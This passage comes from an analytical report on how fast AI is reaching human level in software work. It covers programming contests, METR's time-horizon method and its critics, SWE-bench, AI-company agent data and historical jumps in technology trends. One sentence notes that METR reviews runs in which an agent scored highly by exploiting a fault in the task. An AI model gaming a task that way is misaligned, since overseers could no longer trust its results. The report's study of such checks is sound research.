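- **Age of the contest.** People have studied chess for centuries, and its best players are full-time professionals. The IOI was held for only the 38th time in 2026, and its contestants are still at school. The best people at contest programming may therefore be further below what people could eventually achieve.

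Each of these would make the crossing in programming shorter than in the older games even if the skills were equally hard for AI. StarCraft is a closer comparison because its crossing was also recent, but that crossing took about 21 years and did not reach the level of the best human players. Major companies also gave StarCraft little attention for much of that time.

### Speed, weak tests and hard problems

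When OpenAI announced a rating of about 2700 for o3, some contestants suspected that it came mainly from speed, because Codeforces awards fewer points for a problem as the contest goes on. In *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, raoxj (2024) calculated that a model could earn a rating of 2727 in top-division contests without solving any problem rated that high, if it produced each of its solutions within the first minute. It would have to solve problems rated 1600 to 1700 every time, and problems rated 2100 to 2400 about 60% to 80% of the time.

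OpenAI's paper, published two months later, largely answers this. For each problem o3 solved, the researchers gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts, rather than a score based on its actual speed. They report that using o3's own times would have raised its rating.

o3 could solve hard problems. It solved 8 of the 11 rated from 2700 to 2999, but only 3 of the 24 rated 3000 or above. The best human contestants were still clearly ahead, solving over 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

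In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), Zheng, Cheng and colleagues tested models without external tools. The best model solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones on the first attempt. *AetherCode* (2025) argued that there was still a large gap between models and elite programmers, which had been hidden by easy problems and by weak tests that let some incorrect programs pass.

In 2026, Ficek and colleagues measured GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, at 83.8% on *LiveCodeBench Pro*, but this overall score doesn't show how the model did on the hard problems. The AtCoder final is better evidence that the best systems have closed the gap on hard problems. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that Minaiev considered much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before. One of those two was not solved by any person, so speed on easy problems cannot explain the win.

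Official contests also address the concern about weak tests. At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI submitted its programs directly to an official judge, who evaluated them alongside the students' entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

AI still does much worse when it can make only one attempt. On the 2025 IOI problems, the best single-attempt score among the models Ficek and colleagues compared was 66%, or 396 points, well below the gold threshold. NVIDIA's system outscored the top human contestant at the 2026 IOI by writing 1,800 programs per problem and using the judges' scores to improve them. Ficek and colleagues say the system had the same time and submission limits as the contestants, but not the same resources. The system also depended on quick and reliable scoring, which much everyday software work lacks.

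## Measuring software ability by how long tasks take people

Programming contests rank thousands of people on the same problems, but ordinary software work has no such rankings. To measure progress in this work, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. It calls this length the agent's 50% time horizon. METR predicts that an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

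### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which has five steps:

1. Choose tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with full instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and time them.
3. Run an AI agent six times on each task.
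4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
5. Find the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the average is 70. People and agents generally get the same instructions and tools. METR looks for runs in which an agent earned a high score by exploiting a fault in the task, and reviewers decide whether to change those scores.

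The curve comes from a logistic regression. If p is the agent's probability of success and t is the human time in minutes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of the human time lowers it by b, so a large b means that success falls off quickly as tasks get longer. When success and failure are equally likely, the log-odds are zero. Then log2(t) = a/b, which gives

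50% time horizon = 2^(a/b)

Suppose b is 0.6 and the horizon is 120 minutes. A 480-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log-odds of about 1.39. The agent reaches this on tasks 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than its horizon, which take a person about 24 minutes. Its 99% horizon, calculated the same way, is about 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

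METR also publishes 80% horizons, which come from the same fitted curve. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that this curve cannot fit short and long tasks independently because it has only two adjustable numbers. Suppose the agent in the example improves only on very long tasks, and its new curve has a horizon of 150 minutes and a b of 0.5. Its 80% horizon falls from 24 minutes to 22, even though it has not become worse at any task. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

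### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and look fewer things up.

An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If runs were independent and succeeded at the rates the fitted curve predicts, a system's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual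 figure was 83%. Running an agent more times on the same tasks therefore adds little information, and a better estimate requires new tasks.

A long task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals another fault.

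### From two seconds to a working week

METR has estimated horizons for models going back to 2019. Most of the figures below come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a set of 228 tasks. The figures for the first three models come from its original set of 170.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | Original |
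| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – | Original |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 | 1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours | 1.1 |
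| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.1, corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | – | November 2026 |

The rows from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 include a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. METR corrected it in March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Even a full 20% cut would leave Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 16 minutes, well inside its interval. METR had first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours. Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave it as about 12 hours.

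The horizon grew about 21,600-fold in the seven years from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6. That is a little over 14 doublings, or one every six months on average.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway to the central forecast in February, though the confidence interval was too wide to determine its horizon precisely.

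In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update based on new tasks. Some of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets, and others are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that on the time-horizon scale, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, this matches Cotra's 80th percentile, but the figure is rounded and second-hand, and the new tasks may not be equivalent to those her forecast covered.

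### Doubling times

The doubling time is the time in which the best measured horizon doubles. To estimate it, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons themselves, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method does not build in the exponential growth. METR gave these estimates in January 2026, with confidence intervals in brackets:

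| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In November 2026, the reported doubling time was about 3.6 months, or 110 days. In one year, a horizon grows 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, almost sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days, and tenfold if it doubles every 110 days.

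The November figure of 3.6 months is a smaller change than it may seem. Newsroom America and Faisal both say METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was seven months for models released from 2019 onwards. Four months fits its later estimate for models released since 2023. Recent doublings have clearly been quicker than the average since 2019, but 3.6 months lies between the two January estimates for more recent models, 89 and 131 days (about 2.9 and 4.3 months). Telling whether the faster pace reflects a jump or a lasting change of slope would take a separate analysis.

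Estimates for short periods can change a lot as new models arrive. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 to date, compared with 210 days historically. Five months later, METR estimated 109 days for the whole period since the start of 2024, even on its original tasks.

Changing the tasks can also change the trend. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. On the new set, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates at the start and higher ones at the end make the line steeper, so the drop in the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days reflects the change in tasks rather than new evidence about the models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly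 different mix of difficulties, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

The software that gives a model its tools and manages its work matters less for the trend, but it can affect the results of individual models. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with METR's own software and 78 minutes with the UK AI Security Institute's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon with the Institute's software, 164 minutes compared with 122 with METR's.

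### How good are the human times?

The people METR times are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work in a familiar job. A programmer who has maintained a system for years might finish one of METR's two-hour tasks much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of that programmer's work.

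Other choices make the human times too short. METR averages only successful attempts, and the people who failed would probably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler's (2026) late-November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and Nguyen and Fithian report that it used an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

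METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known, even though it is typically based on about four attempts. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting any other uncertainty. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

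An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time. If all of METR's human times are half what they should be, correcting them doubles every horizon, which moves the line on the chart up without making it steeper. An error by a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it changes the date on which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

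An error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend. One possible cause is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. If METR's times are right for short tasks, but the people who did those tasks would have needed twice the recorded times for the long ones, then the horizon doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 6.5. The doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 114. If METR's experts tend to overestimate how long people need for the long tasks they were unable to time, the true doubling time would be longer than reported.

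### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by replacing the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve f, which had the same shape for every AI system:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log2(t))

The curve could bend but not fall, so longer tasks could not become easier on average. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

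In an invented example, difficulty rises by one point for each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only a quarter of a point per doubling. An AI system improves by two points a year. Its horizon takes six months to grow from 2 minutes to 30 minutes, then almost two years to grow another 15-fold, to seven and a half hours. Someone who looked only at the horizons would see a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, even though the system improved steadily.

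Nguyen and Fithian also built a second model, using methods developed for exams. It estimates every task's difficulty and every AI system's ability together, and allows for similarities between related tasks. To check both models, they fitted them to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every family. Both models beat a simpler one based on METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the generation of GPT-4. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch provides little evidence about whether recent horizons are correct.

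The steady rise in METR's chart remains despite this criticism, but the labels in minutes are misleading for models from GPT-4's generation. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, plotted on a suitable scale, were almost identical to METR's series, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, its series seems to track AI ability more closely than the length of task that AI can do.

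The time a task takes people predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but not for every kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study of video understanding and a 2026 study of a broad range of paid work that both found only a weak relationship. In such fields, a longer horizon is weaker evidence of greater ability. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several factors of ten.

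### Running out of long tasks

The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. Once agents solved most of them, METR had too few failures to tell at what task length success fell to 50%. Time Horizon 1.1 helped by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but months later the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its estimate.

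At this end of the scale, a small change in the fitted curve can change the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and there are too few longer tasks to estimate b precisely. If b is 0.5, the horizon is 6.8 hours. If b is 0.4, it is 11 hours, and if b is 0.3, it is almost 25. Which value fits best could depend on the results of a handful of long tasks, most of them with estimated human times.

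In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By then, the task set was nearly saturated. The longer tasks METR introduced in November raise the limit on what it can measure, but they bring back the problem of measuring how long people take. Timing four people on a week-long task requires at least four weeks of skilled work, and more if some of them fail.

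Nguyen and Fithian studied tasks of up to about 30 hours and see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily for longer tasks. Difficulty could level off again, so that horizons grow very quickly without much gain in ability, or it could rise steeply, so that horizons barely move while ability continues to rise.

The existing data also support several different forecasts. METR found that exponential growth fitted the results for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve to the data because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. But when Moss fitted four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results, all four matched the past data about equally well and gave very different forecasts.

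### Why the scale has no line for human level

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people, not AI systems against a range of people, so no point on the scale marks human level. Nearly everyone it timed was a skilled professional, so the data leave out beginners and may not include the best programmers either. GPT-2's two seconds and a working week are therefore not the start and end of the human range. The series shows how fast AI is improving at software tasks, but not how long AI takes to cross that range.

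An agent with a 12-hour horizon could be more or less reliable than a professional, because people also fail long tasks. An agent that completes half of the 12-hour tasks is more reliable than professionals if they complete 40% of the ones they start, but much less reliable if they complete 90%.

The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes a measure that takes this into account. It compares an AI system's reliability with people's on tasks of the same length, instead of fixing the success rate at 50%. Such a measure can give strange results, like the figure in the title, which is about 845,000 years. Suppose the horizon is the task length at which an AI system and people succeed equally often, and the AI is more reliable on short tasks but its reliability falls slightly faster as tasks get longer. If the AI's log-odds of success are two points higher than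 people's on a one-minute task and fall by 0.2 more each time the task length doubles, the success rates are equal after ten doublings, at about 17 hours. If they fall by only 0.1 more, the rates are equal after 20 doublings, at about two years. If the AI's reliability falls no faster than people's, the AI stays more reliable at every length and the horizon is infinite.

The post concludes that METR's usual horizons probably understate how fast AI is approaching human level, and estimates that AI would reach that level in early 2026. A stronger human baseline moves the date to late 2026. The horizon changes far more than the date, and its author agrees that METR needs better human baselines. Both dates depend on how often METR's contractors failed, and a contractor may give up on a long task for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as running out of time.

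## Software work that has no quick automatic check

A program can score the results of programming contests and most of METR's original tasks. Software engineers also do a lot of work that no program can score, such as writing code that colleagues can maintain, deciding what to build and noticing when a request makes no sense. To reach human level in software engineering as people practise it, AI must be able to do this work too.

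### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, is closer to everyday programming than contests are. It has 2,294 problem reports from 12 open-source projects written in Python. An AI system gets a report and the project's code from that time, and has to write a change that fixes the problem. The benchmark then runs tests that the system has not seen, including some that failed before the original developers fixed the problem and must now pass, and others that already passed and must keep passing. In 2024, OpenAI had programmers look for faulty tasks and released a checked set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified.

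The best model solved about 2% of the benchmark's tasks in 2023. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at about 75%, up from about 64% four months earlier. The rise was slower than in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, where the score reaches 85% by the end of that month. By 2026, the benchmark was saturated. Part of the rise comes from switching to the checked set, which leaves out many unclear or impossible tasks.

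In March 2026, METR reported whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would accept AI-written changes that pass these tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR used that rate as the human baseline and divided the AI systems' approval rates by it. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, while others broke something else or did not actually fix the problem.

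The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. The human changes were final versions, which developers had often revised after comments from reviewers, whereas the AI systems had no chance to revise. The models were also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The study shows that SWE-bench scores overstate how much finished work AI produces, but the models might have met the maintainers' standards with some feedback.

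### Very large projects with cheap checks

AI can do far more when it can easily check its own work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 report from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. Agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One project produced a program that matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other produced a program that was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Both programs had low-quality code.

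The agents had some help from the author, who spent an hour or two writing guidance and later had to remind them of their priorities, ask them to clean up their code and push them to continue when they treated the work as finished.

Redwood Research attributes the agents' success to a simple loop in which an agent writes tests, works until the program passes more of them, then improves the tests. Mistakes matter less because the agent can find and repair them. Suppose a project has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checks, it completes all 100 correctly 0.6% of the time. If tests catch every mistake and the agent can make up to three attempts at each step, its chance of completing the project correctly rises to 98.8%. If the tests miss one mistake in five, that chance is about 35%, so success on a long project depends heavily on how good the checks are.

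Quick automatic checks also help during training, so AI companies can train models on the same kind of work in which the models can later correct their own mistakes.

The author estimated that, in March 2026, the 50% time horizon on tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas was between a month and several years, and that the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter. The 50% horizon was about 20 times as long as the one on METR's tasks, though the author had expected it to be four times as long. These are one researcher's judgements. Others cannot repeat the comparison, because the author did not name the two projects and nobody timed people on them.

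A third project shows that agents can struggle even when their results are easy to check. The agents had to improve a piece of AI research software that was already well optimised, and they made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method had a similar outcome.

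### Evaluations and philosophical arguments

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations (tests of AI systems) and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. METR nevertheless rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if an evaluation can meet METR's minimum standard without its researchers wanting to use it.

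In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is a direct comparison with human performance, whereas the evaluation task uses a standard set by METR's staff. Many professional programmers might also fail to design an evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful, so a model that falls short of that standard could still be well within the human range.

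Performance on the evaluation task clearly improved over a year, but it is hard to turn such verdicts into a rate of progress. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Redwood's author thinks AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent, particularly in areas that are hard to train with reinforcement learning. If so, the gap between the two will grow for a while even though both are improving.

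### What agents complete inside AI companies

AI companies can see how agents perform on work that somebody needs done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of each task and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person.

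Success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If most of those had no clear way to check the result, the published rates are weak evidence about such work. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

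In November, OpenAI published new figures on the AI agents it uses for research, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a model after training.

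In September, OpenAI had also announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't contradict the 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction and the 46% counts only tasks completed without help.

### Naam's criticism of benchmark horizons

The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures undermine the best-known forecasts of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmarks imply, all at an 80% success rate.

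| Horizon at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Benchmark estimate for the leading model on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The last estimate is 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, and that real work is messier.

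The largest ratios are high partly because they compare results from different models. When Naam compares OpenAI's internal results with the benchmark estimate for the same model, the ratio falls from 133 to 33.

The benchmark horizons in the table are also estimates, since METR did not measure them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and a formula converts that score into a METR horizon. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is well beyond what METR could measure with its earlier tasks.

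#### Different tasks and success rates

METR gives its agents full instructions and chooses tasks that have a solution, but researchers at a company may ask for something vague or impossible, or change their minds halfway through. Failures on such requests shorten an agent's 80% horizon more than its 50% horizon. Suppose an agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, and 15% of requests fail whatever the agent does. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others (0.80/0.85). This makes its 80% horizon five times shorter, but its 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter.

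The figures suggest that something like this happens at OpenAI. Its agents have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, yet they complete 46% of tasks that are 10 to 20 times as long. By contrast, GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was only 5.5 times its 80% horizon (2 hours 17 minutes versus 25 minutes, as tdo reports). OpenAI's agents apparently fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI figures are from different months and may not count success in the same way.

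The choice of tasks could also make the internal results look too good. Researchers are unlikely to give an agent work they expect it to get wrong, so the hardest parts of their jobs may be missing from the data.

A task's length may also be a poor guide to its difficulty in some real work. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. If price roughly follows the hours of work, employers can learn little from a model's time horizon about which of those jobs it can do.

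#### Different human times

METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's figures rely on an estimate of how long a person would take. If that person is a researcher who already knows the code, OpenAI would count the same task as much shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, reports that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A correction of that size would reduce the 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold.

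A ratio between horizons also exaggerates the difference in ability in this part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. The stretch from 12 to 30 minutes contributes a factor of 2.5 to Naam's ratio. Removing it leaves a factor of about 13 in the range where longer tasks are clearly harder.

These corrections overlap, so multiplying them together would remove too much of the gap. Comparing results at 50% success avoids some of the problems. Recent models have a horizon of about a working week (40 hours) on METR's new tasks, while OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours. That is a gap of 10 to 20 times, and familiarity with the code could account for most or all of it. But in March, Redwood Research estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and internal tasks at AI companies was only two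 or three times, and saw no sign that it was growing quickly. METR has since changed its tasks, so the increase could come from the new tasks, from a real widening of the gap, or from both.

#### Slower growth

Naam's finding about growth is harder to dismiss, because a constant error in METR's human times would leave the doubling time unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian's result makes the slow growth even more surprising, because if OpenAI's tasks behave like METR's, an improving agent should pass quickly through horizons of 2 to 30 minutes.

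The success rate on one-hour tasks could stay level while agents become much more capable if researchers give them harder work as they improve. OpenAI reports that its staff increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks, and two requests that would each take a person an hour can differ a lot in difficulty. A fixed share of impossible requests could also hold the 80% horizon down. If 20% of requests are impossible, no improvement in the agent can raise its success rate above 80%.

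Another possible reason is that AI really is improving more slowly at work that is hard to check. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own evidence of faster progress comes mainly from programming and mathematics. The period from June to October is too short to distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI could test them by giving each new model the same set of old requests and having the researchers who made those requests judge the results.

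Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a day does not mean an agent can take over a day of an employee's work. But his ratios of 33 to 177 do not reliably measure how much benchmarks overstate ability, because the figures he compares differ in their tasks, their human times and, for the largest ratios, their models. His evidence for slower growth deserves more weight than these ratios.

### Several crossings in one occupation

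AI reaches and surpasses the human range at different times for different software engineering skills. By mid-2026, it had beaten the best people at contest programming. It could also do months of work on a large project with good tests, though a careful engineer would want to rewrite the code. Yet it still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff did not find the evaluations it designed useful. The differences are larger still for work that depends on looking at a screen, where METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen.

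AI took about four and a half years to cross the human range in contest programming, but that figure cannot stand for software engineering as a whole. If AI has to match the best engineers at every part of the job, the crossing ends only when it matches them at the part that takes it longest, and that had not happened by late 2026. If an employer counts only total output, the crossing ends sooner, because great speed at some tasks can make up for weakness at others.

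Suppose an engineer spends half the week on work that is easy to check and half on work that needs judgement. If agents do the first half ten times as fast, the week's work takes 55% as long and the engineer produces about 1.8 times as much. The employer still needs the engineer for the second half, even though the agents are far above human level at the first.

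## Discontinuities: jumps in level and changes of speed

AI can pass through the human range in many small steps, in one large jump, or at a pace that changes along the way. Chess programs took small steps. The pattern is less clear in Go between 2015 and 2017 and in software since 2024. The difference matters for forecasts because progress may return to its old rate after a jump, whereas a faster pace means AI reaches every later level sooner.

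### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, measures the size of a discontinuity, or jump above the earlier trend, in years:

years ahead = (progress since the last record / earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

In the investigation's example, a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new version reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the new version is 95 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large.

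Subtracting the elapsed years prevents a delayed advance from counting as a jump. If a technology doesn't improve for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, it has only returned to its trend (AI Impacts, 2019).

The earlier rate depends partly on judgement, because researchers must decide what shape the trend had. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the largest British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along an ever-steeper hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

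### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts gathered around 90 suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes. It investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas, and 20 of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' progress. Ten events produced a large, robust jump.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead |
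|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
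| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower.

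People could have predicted some of these jumps. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years before 1919, but none of that progress counted towards the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until a plane had enough range to cross the ocean. By then, planes were far faster than ships. A benchmark can hide progress in the same way if an AI agent can't score at all without an ability it still lacks.

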